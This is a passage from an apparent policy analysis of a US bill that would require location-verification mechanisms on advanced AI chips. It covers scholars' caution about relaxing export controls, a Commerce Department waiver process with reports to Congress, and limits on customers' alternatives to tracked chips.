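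O'Gara and colleagues make a similar argument but are more cautious. They think regulators might need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before removing existing controls, and would probably keep other safeguards as well. A more realistic benefit is that the United States might not extend its controls to more countries. Rough location checks probably aren't enough to justify selling the most advanced chips to an adversary, but they might reassure officials about sales to Malaysia.

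In case the trade groups turn out to be right, the bill would require Commerce to assess foreign AI chips every year and let it waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American companies. Commerce would also have to find that the mechanisms were inconsistent with national security and that its other powers hadn't dealt with the competition from foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before a waiver. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that China can't currently make enough chips to meet world demand, so most customers who dislike being tracked have few other places to buy. If that changes, customers could buy chips not covered by the requirements and run their agents on those.
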